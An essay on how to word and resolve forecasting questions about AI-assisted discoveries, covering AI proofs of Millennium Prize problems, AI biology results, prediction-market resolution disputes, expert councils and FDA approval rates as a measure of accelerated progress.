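A panel of experts can judge importance, but its members may disagree even about a result that nobody doubts. In September 2026 OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down. Conover (2026) reports in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that the company put thousands of AI agents on it. Quanta Magazine judged that the proof, if it held up, would be by far the most important one an AI model had found. But in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*,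 mathematicians told Brumfiel (2026) that the solution wasn't teaching them much. Both views are reasonable, because a proof can solve a famous problem without giving anyone ideas for the next one. The question's author has to tell the panel which kind of importance counts.

Finally, the author can wait for a journal or a prize committee to recognize the result, but journals make mistakes. In May 2016 *Nature Biotechnology* published a paper reporting that an enzyme called NgAgo could edit genes in human cells. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and its authors retracted the paper in August 2017. A question that required only peer review would have resolved yes during those 15 months.

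Prizes are more selective, but they come late and go to people. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold. That award could make a question about "a Nobel Prize for AI work" resolve yes, even though it honored two people for building an AI system rather than for a discovery the system made.

### LEAP's Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. In the 2025 survey that included the drug-sales question, LEAP also asked whether AI would solve one of them or substantially assist in doing so. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

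Panelists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 15 months after that remark. Then, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. So the event that most of the experts thought unlikely before 2030 has happened twice, though that doesn't settle whether LEAP's question resolves yes.

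Under Murphy and colleagues' full criteria, the Clay Institute must credibly report that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who testify that AI substantially assisted them. Five mathematicians from the problem's field vote on whether the assistance was substantial, and a majority must agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without credible reports from the institute, the question resolves no.

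The Clay Mathematics Institute has come close to making such a report. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". But it adds that the journey to "rigorous human understanding" lies ahead, and it still refers to the Navier–Stokes results as claims. The Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (2026) reports that in November the institute's list marked Navier–Stokes as "Active" and Riemann as "Unsolved". On a strict reading, the criteria are not yet met, though a plain statement from the institute could change that.

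A resolver would then have to judge AI's share of the work differently for the two proofs. For Navier–Stokes, the criteria require no vote if AI found the solution. But *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes a complaint against OpenAI by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related problems with Alpöge. Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed out their own results alongside it. The resolver would have to look into that dispute before crediting AI alone.

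The panel does need to vote on the Riemann proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account. He says that he steered the work, first in an easier area of mathematics and then in one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof fills about 17 million lines of code, which would take one person almost 700 years to write at 100 finished lines per working day. If "AI's part" includes the code, people could hardly have produced it without AI. If it means only the late suggestion, the panel has to guess whether Alpöge or someone else would have thought of it. The problem had resisted everyone for 167 years, which favors voting that AI was needed. The panel should still ask for the records of the work, because Alpöge's employer sells Claude.

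### The prize's waiting period

LEAP's criteria don't require anyone to win the prize, but many panelists with low forecasts assumed they did, as did Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and LEAP author. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the institute that awards the prize must consider the problem solved, and that its rules require a two-year wait after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but his forecasts of 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 were well above the median expert's.

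Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a two-year wait begins when a solution appears in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal. The institute decides whether to appoint a committee to examine the solution only after the wait has ended and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. Alpöge posted his proof as code on his personal website, not as a research paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). The institute can relax its conditions for an outlet if experts advise that a published solution is likely correct. Even if it had accepted the website on the day he posted the proof, the wait would last until November 2028.

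The answer therefore depends on what "solved" means:

| Meaning of "solved" | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof exists and a computer has checked it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The institute reports a solution, and any required panel vote succeeds | Likely | Very likely | Almost certain |
| The institute awards the prize | No, unless it changes its rules | Only if a qualifying outlet publishes by the end of 2028 and the review is quick | Likely |

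The only prize awarded so far took much longer than two years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in March 2010. At that pace, a prize for the Riemann proof would come in 2034.

The institute could also withhold a prize for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Its rules allow this if it cannot settle who deserves the credit. They also keep its deliberations confidential for 50 years, so a resolver might never learn whether the institute doubted the proof or its authorship.

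The choice of meaning can greatly change a forecaster's score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Mayland's 2% scores 0.0004 if the 2027 question resolves no, but 0.96 if it resolves yes, close to the worst possible score of 1. The choice also affects what can be learned from the experts' 10%. No one can tell from that figure how much they underestimated AI, because a panelist who thought a proof by 2027 was 50% likely, but saw only a 20% chance that the institute would recognize it in time, would also have answered 10%.

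### Why mathematics is easier to check than biology

Alpöge wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so nobody had to wait for a journal to find out whether it was correct. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. People still have to check that the code states the right theorem and adds no extra assumptions, but that takes far less work than reading the whole proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, contrasts this process with the months that mathematicians usually need to check a proof. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its main library endorsed the proof the next day. The Navier–Stokes proof also passed a Lean check.

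Biology has no equivalent of the kernel that checks proofs in a proof assistant. An enzyme that cuts DNA in a test tube may do nothing in a human cell, and an effect seen in one laboratory's cells may come from contamination. Another team therefore has to repeat the experiment, which takes months and money, and if the repeat fails, the team may only have done it badly. Testing a few kinds of cell also can't prove that an effect will hold in all of them.

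However, Lean only checks whether a proof is correct. People still have to judge who had the decisive idea and how important the result is, which is about as hard in mathematics as in biology.

### Other questions and bets

The two proofs also test the wording of questions on the forecasting sites. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the AI's proof. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The Riemann proof does not qualify because Alpöge guided the search. The Navier–Stokes proof may qualify once a journal accepts it, if "operating independently" allows people to choose the problem and set up the agents.

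On the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters put the chance at 38% in November 2025. The question needs to specify which date determines the "next" solution. The Navier–Stokes solution was announced first, but the Riemann proof could count as next if the resolver goes by the date of journal publication or of the prize.

A Manifold market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted Clay Institute submission" as evidence. The institute doesn't accept submissions, so no one can provide the second kind of evidence. Anyone who cites another body's procedure in resolution criteria should read that body's rules first.

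Ren and Khoja also forecast a 70% chance that at least four of the seven problems will be solved by 2040, whether or not AI gets the credit. If a checked proof is enough, Poincaré, Navier–Stokes and Riemann count as three, so only one more is needed.

The best-known bet in this area covers more than mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, made it at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if, by the end of 2027, AI can do eight of the ten tasks they listed. Most of the tasks concern writing, film, games or code, but one is to make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement.

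Brundage can win without that task, so the result of the bet won't show whether AI made a discovery unless the judges publish a verdict on each item. The judges may also find "Nobel-caliber" hard to apply by the deadline, because Nobel committees often wait decades to recognize a discovery. The Riemann proof is probably important enough, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and Alpöge's guidance was more than "little" involvement.

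### Two biology results from late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic credited Claude with finding a possible new mechanism for editing genes. Amodei said Claude had taken part in discovering a new enzyme system, which means humans could have contributed much of the discovery. Software can search genomes and suggest what an unknown enzyme does, but testing the suggestion requires a laboratory to make the enzyme and mix it with DNA.

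The word "possible" matters even more than "taken part". After finding a new enzyme system, researchers still have to show that it changes DNA, that people can aim it at a sequence of their choice, and that this works in human cells. Each claim needs its own experiment, and only the last would make the system a rival to CRISPR in medicine. This may not take long, since CRISPR went from cutting chosen DNA in a test tube to editing human cells in about seven months.

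Biologists would probably have found the enzyme system without Claude. They have searched bacterial DNA for such systems for years, and in 2023 a team from MIT, the Broad Institute and the U.S. National Institutes of Health reported using a fast sorting algorithm to find 188 previously unknown groups of CRISPR-linked genes. Most such finds never become useful tools. To credit Claude with more than speed, a resolver would need evidence that it found something the usual searches miss.

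OpenAI's result has clearer laboratory evidence but is a smaller achievement. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, the company reported that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

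An 11% success rate is useful because researchers can test many designs. If every design has the same independent chance of binding, testing 20 gives a 1 − 0.89²⁰ = 90% chance that at least one binds. But specialized programs could already design such proteins, so people could have obtained similar ones without this model. Reported success rates for BindCraft, one such program, range from 10% to 100% depending on the target. The new result is that a general-purpose model can do the same work. Binding is also only a first step, since a protein can bind to its target without changing how the target behaves.

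Applied to all four results, the tests give different answers:

| Result | Worked without detailed guidance | Would not exist without AI | Important | Recognized by a journal or prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | Probably | Disputed, since others were working on related problems | Yes for the answer, unclear for the method | Not by the Clay Institute's prize |
| Riemann proof | No | Probably | Yes | Not by the Clay Institute's prize |
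| Claude's possible gene-editing system | Not shown by "taken part" | Probably not | Depends on whether it works in human cells | A company announcement is not enough |
| OpenAI's protein designs | Partly, with help from specialized models | No | As a demonstration, not yet as biology | A news report in a journal is not enough |

No result passes all four tests, so a question that required them all would resolve no today, despite two of the most famous proofs in mathematics. For biology, it makes more sense to drop the requirement that AI work alone, because Amodei expects powerful AI to tell people which experiments to run.

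### Criteria for a biology discovery

"A major discovery in biology" is too broad for any panel to apply consistently. A question about one kind of tool is easier to judge, and gene editing suits Amodei's argument because CRISPR is his main example:

> Will an AI system discover a new mechanism for editing genes between January 1, 2027, and December 31, 2031? A dated log must show that the system identified the mechanism and predicted what it does before anyone tested it. The mechanism does not count if anyone suggested it to the system or had already found it, even in unpublished work. Two laboratories with no financial ties to the AI's developer or to each other must then use the mechanism to edit a chosen gene in human cells and publish their methods. At least four of five gene-editing researchers, named before forecasting opens, must agree that the mechanism can make a useful change that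 existing tools cannot make, or can make only much less reliably. The log must date from between 2027 and 2031, but the laboratories and the researchers have until December 31, 2034. The question resolves no if any condition is unmet by then.

The log records what the AI did, so there is no need to guess what people would have done without it. A company could edit its logs later, so it should deposit a digital fingerprint of each one with an outside body when the log is made. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the text. Depositing only the fingerprint also lets the company keep the finding secret until it has filed for a patent.

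These rules would have worked well on the earlier cases. NgAgo would have failed because other laboratories could not make it work. A result like Imperial College's would fail because people had found it first. CRISPR would have passed the laboratory condition with years to spare, since several teams had used it to edit human cells by early 2013.

The rules will miss some real discoveries. A company may keep no usable log, and a scientist who works with an AI system all day may be unable to say who suggested what. The panel's standard also favors tools whose advantage is obvious early, so the repeated DNA reported in 1987 would not have met it. A yes would therefore be strong evidence that AI had made a discovery, but a no would be weaker evidence that it had not.

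Claude's September finding falls outside the period, which keeps forecasters from betting on a candidate they already know. It deserves a separate question on whether two independent laboratories will use the system to edit a chosen gene in human cells by the end of 2028. That question has no attribution clause, so forecasters would only have to predict whether the enzymes work.

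## How resolution disputes arise and how they are settled

Even detailed criteria can be disputed once there is evidence to judge. Manifold's market on AlphaFold-like drugs had six numbered criteria and a request to read them carefully, but it resolved yes on a drug whose Phase I trial was arguably unfinished.

### The AlphaFold-like drug market

The market asked whether a drug designed with a significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system would pass a Phase I trial by the end of 2025. A tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, inspired it. Manifold lists these conditions for a yes:

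- The AI system uses deep learning to predict protein structures or design new proteins, at least about as accurately as AlphaFold 2.
- The system played a crucial role in the drug's design, according to a paper, a patent filing or an official statement from the developer.
- The drug completed Phase I with acceptable safety and tolerability, as reported by the developer or a regulator.
- The drug would probably earn at least $1 billion over its lifetime if approved.
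- The trial took place in North America, Japan, Australia, New Zealand or one of the listed European countries, unless Western scientists widely trusted a trial held elsewhere.
- The evidence was public by January 31, 2026.

A sentence below the list added that the last day of the trial had to fall no later than December 31, 2025.

In July 2025 the price implied a 19% chance. Traders had no good candidate at first. One suggested a malaria vaccine, because AlphaFold 2 had helped reveal the structure of the protein it targets, but could not connect the finished vaccine to AlphaFold 2. In late September, Generate:Biomedicines announced Phase I results for GB-0895, its asthma antibody, and later said the drug would go straight to Phase III. The price was 68% shortly before the market's creator resolved it to yes on December 15.

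The case for GB-0895 was that its developer said it had engineered the antibody with generative AI, and that a rival drug with the same target was earning almost $1 billion a year. One trader also argued that it would be worrying if a company started Phase III without acceptable safety results from Phase I.

Another trader sold some yes shares because the Phase I trial would not technically end until May 2027. The trader agreed that the drug met the spirit of the question, but wasn't sure whether it met the exact wording, or which of the two the creator cared about.

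In the explanation, the creator cited the registration of the Phase III trial, a confident press release and the absence of bad news since September. The creator had also consulted Claude Opus 4.5, whose answer was that the drug, GB-0895, met every criterion except that it had not technically passed Phase I. The creator estimated that GB-0895 had met at least 90% of what "complete" required. The creator conceded that the FDA had not formally approved the trial, but the criteria did not require that.

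The FDA gives no such approval. A company studies its own Phase I results and starts the next trial unless the agency objects, so "pass" in the title doesn't refer to any event a resolver could look up. "Complete" refers to the last day of the trial, which was 17 months away if the trader was right about May 2027. The creator answered the weak objection about the FDA but not the one about the date. On a literal reading, the market should have stayed open and then resolved no, unless the company ended the trial early.

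Yes was still the more informative answer for anyone who wanted to know how AI drugs were doing, because GB-0895 had gone through enough safety testing to enter Phase III. One trader who lost money called it a good resolution. But most of the relevant facts about the drug were public by mid-December, so the 68% was largely a forecast of how one person would read the word "complete".

AI's contribution got less attention, although the criteria were weaker there because a statement from the developer was enough. No trader compared Generate's software with AlphaFold 2 in the written comments, though the first criterion required that comparison. The creator was curious how much of the work the AI had done, but didn't expect the company to disclose it in depth soon.

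The main argument could have been prevented by adding the rule "A drug has passed Phase I when its developer gives the first dose in a Phase II or Phase III trial." Companies often announce the date of a first dose. If the reported start of GB-0895's Phase III trial on December 3 refers to a first dose, the market would also have resolved yes under this rule, without the dispute.

### What causes disputes

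Juan Gil, who studied forecasting questions at the think tank Rethink Priorities, distinguishes two faults in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, and the GB-0895 market had both. A question is ambiguous if people can reasonably disagree about how it should resolve, and misaligned if its rules are clear but measure something other than what the asker wanted to know. Fixing one fault can make the other worse. For example, a strict rule about a trial's last day is unambiguous, but it would have excluded a drug that most traders thought should count.

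Ordinary words cause many of the ambiguities. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, the meaning of "restaurant", "regularly" and "sell" was unclear. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away. Gil reports that the bet went to an arbiter, who remained uncertain after ruling. They could have written, "On at least 20 days between October and December 2021, a business open to the public charges between $1 and $100 for the item." In medical questions, "widely available" and "durably reversed" need similarly specific definitions.

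Sometimes the definition is clear but the named source doesn't release the information needed to settle the question. The betting site Tradesports once ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace, with the U.S. Department of Defense as the only accepted source. North Korea launched a missile, but the department refused to confirm the details, citing national security, and the contract resolved to "no." A fallback rule would have prevented this: "If the department has not confirmed or denied the launch within 14 days, reports by two named news agencies decide." Confidential trial applications create the same problem for RAND's question about a drug tested only on computers.

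A company that stands to gain from a claim may also control the evidence for it. In the summer of 2025, several AI companies privately tried new models on the problems of the International Math Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that their models had earned unofficial gold medals by solving five of the six problems. A resolver who relies on such announcements can't easily tell how many attempts a company made or what help the model had. Better wording would be, "The result counts only if people with no financial interest in the company run the system and grade its answers." For drugs, the equivalent is to let outside chemists see the design records.

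Independent sources are safer, but people can tamper with them. Polymarket took bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad and settled them using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the map wrongly showed the town as captured a few hours before the deadline. The market resolved yes, and the false advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the edit was unapproved and dismissed a staff member. Requiring the map to show the capture for seven days in a row would probably have prevented this. Any milestone that depends on a web page, such as a public count of diseases cured by AI, needs a similar rule.

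Forecasters can also influence what people say. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended a call with investors by reading five words because traders had bet on whether anyone would say them. Only about $50,000 was at stake, and he later called it trolling. A drug company could just as easily add "AI-designed" to a press release because of a similar bet.

A question that is resolved early can be resolved wrongly if the accurate figure is published later. Kalshi ran a market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars that was to resolve when a major news source published the figure. *The New York Times* published a number within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept to the first number, so traders who had predicted the true audience lost. The rule should have resolved the market to the latest figure published within 14 days of the broadcast.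 Early counts of new cancer cases are also too low, because some cases are reported late, so a cancer milestone should say which data release will be used.

Rules can also change after people have bet. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI could win gold by 2025, and Christiano about 8%. The market would resolve yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had done it. After trading began, an update removed 2022 from the qualifying years. In July 2024 the title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", which could extend the deadline by a year.

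Traders in that market argued over whether a new model could qualify by taking the 2024 exam after the event. Two of them made large bets on opposite sides, 10,000 and 5,000 units of play money, before Christiano wrote that he would now judge only by the 2025 olympiad. The original rule could have included this requirement: "The developer must finish building the system before the first day of the olympiad it takes." According to a comment on the same market, its criteria were not good enough for Manifold's sweepstakes version.

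Adding more conditions does not always help. Yudkowsky had complained about an earlier version of the challenge that required the AI to be open-source, because a capable AI could then fail on a technicality. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) includes that condition, so a company's secret model can't resolve it however well it performs. The condition makes sense for tracking what the public can use, but it is misleading as a test of what AI can do.

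Finally, events can take a form that nobody considered. On January 3, 2026, U.S. forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the U.S. government announced that it would run the country. Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and it resolved its invasion market to no because the forces didn't seem to be trying to hold territory. The definition depended on intentions, which a resolver can't see. A rule about actions would have been clearer, such as "An invasion means that at least 1,000 foreign troops remain on Venezuelan soil for 72 hours." Similarly, a question about curing a disease should depend on patients' results, whatever the developer intended the drug to do.

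### Who decides, and how to appeal

No wording prevents every dispute, so the choice of resolver matters as well:

| Resolver | Who can appeal | Cost of appealing | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market's creator (Manifold) | Any trader, in the comments or to the site's moderators | Nothing | One person reads the rules loosely, possibly while holding shares |
| Platform staff (Metaculus) | Any forecaster, by tagging the administrators | Nothing, but late complaints need stronger evidence | The question is void and nobody gets a score |
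| A vote of token holders (Polymarket) | Anyone who puts up a bond | The bond, if the vote goes the other way | Voters follow the expected majority instead of the evidence |
| A standing expert council | Usually the forecasting site, on its users' behalf | The experts' time, and a wait for the next meeting | Forecasters predict the members' opinions instead of the event |
| A later survey of the experts | Nobody, once the experts have voted | Not applicable | Forecasters misunderstand what they are predicting |

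A question's creator can decide quickly and knows what they meant to ask. But the creator of the GB-0895 question decided 16 days before betting was due to close and 47 days before the planned resolution date. Waiting would have done little harm and might have shown whether the trial was going to end in time.

Metaculus would probably have treated the drug differently, because its administrators follow the written criteria whenever they can. They ignore a question's background text if it conflicts with the criteria. They resolve a question as "ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, and "annul" it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them or one of its assumptions has failed. Forecasters get no score either way, which is fairer than penalizing them for a reasonable reading but can waste ten years of forecasts.

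Metaculus administrators can clarify an open question, preferably soon after it opens and without changing its meaning much. They can also correct an incorrect resolution. Metaculus asks for stronger evidence from anyone who first complains after a question has closed, so forecasters have a good reason to raise problems early.

On Polymarket, disputes go to people who hold a cryptocurrency called UMA. They stake their tokens on an answer, and those who vote with the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. Each voter therefore tries to guess how the others will vote, and the truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. Holders also want people to keep trusting the system, since their tokens would otherwise lose value.

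Polymarket's resolution process went wrong in March 2025 over a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Voters had already decided that an apparent agreement in February didn't count. According to *Mantic Monday*, a group of traders who held yes shares waited until Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting, then argued for yes again. An employee recommended no with two minutes left, which was too late to change the vote, so Polymarket switched its recommendation to yes. Voting no, the better answer, was risky because voters in the minority were penalized, and the final count was 99% for yes.

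Such failures are rare among the roughly 1,000 markets that Polymarket resolves each month. A single failure would matter more in a list of 20 medical milestones, because it would affect a twentieth of the list and forecasters might have waited ten years for the decision.

### Resolution councils

A council of experts can answer questions for which no official source exists. The fullest proposal for using one is in *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), also known as the "Long list of AI questions", which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned. Many of its questions resolve to a council's best estimate. One is when at least 15% of U.S. patents will go to designs generated primarily by AI. The patent office can't supply that number, since applicants don't have to say how much of the work AI did. Another is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models, which the council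 is to estimate in good faith because China probably won't publish the figure.

Parallel Forecast had already started something similar, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. Forecasting projects could submit a question through a form and hear within a week whether the council would take it. The council planned to have at least five members with technical training in AI, from different organizations, who would decide by majority vote. They could also rule on things nobody had tried, such as whether the AI of 2020 could have taught itself to play Othello at a superhuman level. An attribution clause sometimes needs this kind of judgment, for example on whether chemists would have found a molecule without AI.

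The plan did not require council members to explain their votes. They should have to when a question may affect a company's reputation, because forecasters can't learn how a council thinks from a yes or no alone. Gil points out that when an arbiter is unpredictable, forecasters have to predict its ruling as well as the event on every question. Parallel Forecast's plan to publish a record of past verdicts would help, since the council could then treat similar drugs alike.

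A council must also remain in place until its questions are resolved. Metaculus uses "resolution councils" for questions it thinks could be among its most important 1%. A council may consist of a single person, and Metaculus can replace a member who is unavailable. A list of medical milestones that runs to 2036 should name substitutes at the start and bar all of them from betting.

### When experts predict their own panel

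LEAP tried another way to resolve a question with no objective answer. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. LEAP then asked its panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The experts' average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%.

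The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard challenged that reading in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The pseudonymous blogger titotal then worked through the mathematics in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and argued that the institute had confused three quantities: the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common answer, and the share of panelists who would choose it.

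The difference can be large. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is 36%, although her own probability of rapid progress is 23%. If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. If another expert had the same view of her colleagues but answered 23%, she would believe the chance of rapid progress was only (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 4%.

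Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question that was asked, but it doesn't establish what the panelists believed, because nobody can tell how each of them read the question.

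The institute's Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel because it gives a result that researchers can score and separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what that expert thinks others will conclude. He also noted that the report's main findings did not depend on this one question. These are fair points, but most readers wanted to know how likely rapid progress was. titotal proposes asking for that probability directly and adding separate, scorable questions about the panel. For Amodei's promise about "relics of the past", a survey could first ask experts how likely cancer is to be one by November 2036, and then what share of a named group of oncologists will say that it is.

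### A checklist for testing criteria

*Mantic Monday* suggests using language models for the tedious work of writing out unlikely cases, though they may invent facts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that both writes and resolves questions. The GB-0895 market suggests a more modest use, which is to have a model look for problems in a question's criteria before anyone makes a forecast. Claude found the weak point in that market's criteria, but only after 81 people had traded on them. For questions about Amodei's predictions, the models should come from several companies, because his company, Anthropic, makes Claude.

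Before publishing a question, its author should do the following:

1. **Try invented outcomes.** Give the criteria, without the background text, to three people and three language models. Ask each to resolve ten imaginary cases, including a drug that enters Phase III while its Phase I trial is still running. Rewrite any rule on which they disagree.
2. **Try real cases.** Apply the criteria to events whose importance is already known, such as the hepatitis C pills or the failed gene editor NgAgo. If an answer seems absurd, change the rule or the question's title.
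3. **Look for a dated event.** Replace words such as "passes" or "succeeds" with something a person does on a particular day, such as giving a first dose or signing an approval letter.
4. **Look up last year's answer.** If the named source doesn't contain it, the source probably won't contain the answer in 2036 either. Name a second source and say when it takes over.
5. **Check who could fake a yes.** If a company could do it with a press release, or one employee by editing a web page, require independent confirmation and a waiting period.
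6. **Set three deadlines.** Give separate dates for the event, the evidence and the decision, and say whether later corrections to the data count.
7. **Describe a no.** Some questions can only resolve yes or become void. Say what happens if the trial stops early, the company is sold or the survey ends.
8. **Name the resolver.** Include substitutes, a ban on betting, a duty to give reasons, and a period of perhaps 30 days in which anyone can object for free. Someone other than the resolver should hear the objections.
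9. **Pay people to find faults.** Polymarket has offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for flaws in its criteria. One week of public comment is cheap compared with ten years of forecasts.
10. **Freeze the rules.** After forecasting opens, allow only dated clarifications that don't change the meaning. If a larger change is needed, close the old question to new forecasts, score it under its original rules and open a new one.

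## Assembling the list and reading its results

Even a question that passes all ten checks can't test compression by itself, because compression is a claim about the speed of progress, which can't be measured from a single event. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, for example, that will be about 11 years after developers started work on the drug, which is close to the usual pace. To detect a tenfold speed-up, someone has to count similar events for several years and compare their rate with the earlier one.

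### The approval rate as a test

New drug approvals in the United States are the easiest such rate to look up. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) counts 46 novel drugs approved in 2025, meaning drugs that had never been on the U.S. market. The counts from 2016 to 2025 were 22, 46, 59, 48, 53, 50, 37, 54, 50 and 46, a total of 465, or 46.5 a year. At ten times that rate, the FDA would approve as many new drugs each year as it did in that whole decade.

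The count rose 2.7-fold between 2016 and 2018, then fell by more than a third by 2022, and AI had little to do with either change. An FDA spokesperson told PharmaCircle that sharp swings are normal and that the number generally depends on how many applications the agency receives. Averaging over three years reduces the standard deviation from about 10 to about 6, if the years are independent. An average of 93, twice the usual number, would almost certainly reflect a real change.

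Counts from a short period can mislead, as this year's drug approvals show. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 approvals by September 11, a pace of about 57 for the year. Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, counted 22 in the third quarter. Multiplying that quarter by four gives 88, which would suggest that approvals had nearly doubled.

Forecasters have expected far fewer than 465 approvals. Barnett asked Metaculus users *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?*, and in about September 2024 the median of 18 forecasters was 58, which is 1.25 times the recent average and about the same as the pace of 2026. The middle half of the forecast ran from 34.5 to 102, and 2.2% of it was above 1,000. The forecasters therefore gave a tenfold rise a chance of between 2.2% and 25%, probably near the bottom of that range.

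A low forecast for 2035 is compatible with much of Amodei's argument. At today's pace, a drug approved in 2035 will have entered trials between 2025 and 2028. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2030, and a large increase in new drugs seven to ten years later, could also have answered 58.

In the long run, yearly approvals equal the number of drugs that enter trials each year multiplied by the share that succeed. At Chancellor's success rate of 6.7%, 46.5 approvals a year require about 700 entrants. A tenfold rise could come from 7,000 entrants at today's success rate, from 700 at a 67% success rate, or from increasing both, for example to 2,200 entrants and 21%. The industry expects much less growth. Axios reports survey data suggesting that the number of new drug programs could grow by more than 10% in three to five years.

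This calculation doesn't include the length of trials. Suppose trials and review took five years instead of ten and nothing else changed. Patients would get every drug sooner, but yearly approvals would rise only temporarily, as five years' worth of drugs (about 230) arrived early, and then return to 46.5. A list therefore needs one milestone for the number of drugs approved each year and another for the time trials and review take.

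### What the approval count leaves out

Amodei's favorite examples of progress would hardly affect this count. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* explains that the count leaves out vaccines and cell and gene therapies, which a different FDA center approves. That excludes CAR-T therapy, the CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease and the COVID-19 vaccines. Adding the other center's novel products raises the 2025 total from 46 to 58, and a test of Amodei's claim should use the larger figure.

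New uses for old drugs don't add to the count of novel drugs either. In November 2026 the FDA approved Gazyva as the first drug for primary membranous nephropathy, a kidney disease, according to The Priority Review's *The stream for Friday, November 13, 2026* (2026), an automated digest of official notices. Gazyva was already on sale as a cancer drug, so the count stayed the same.

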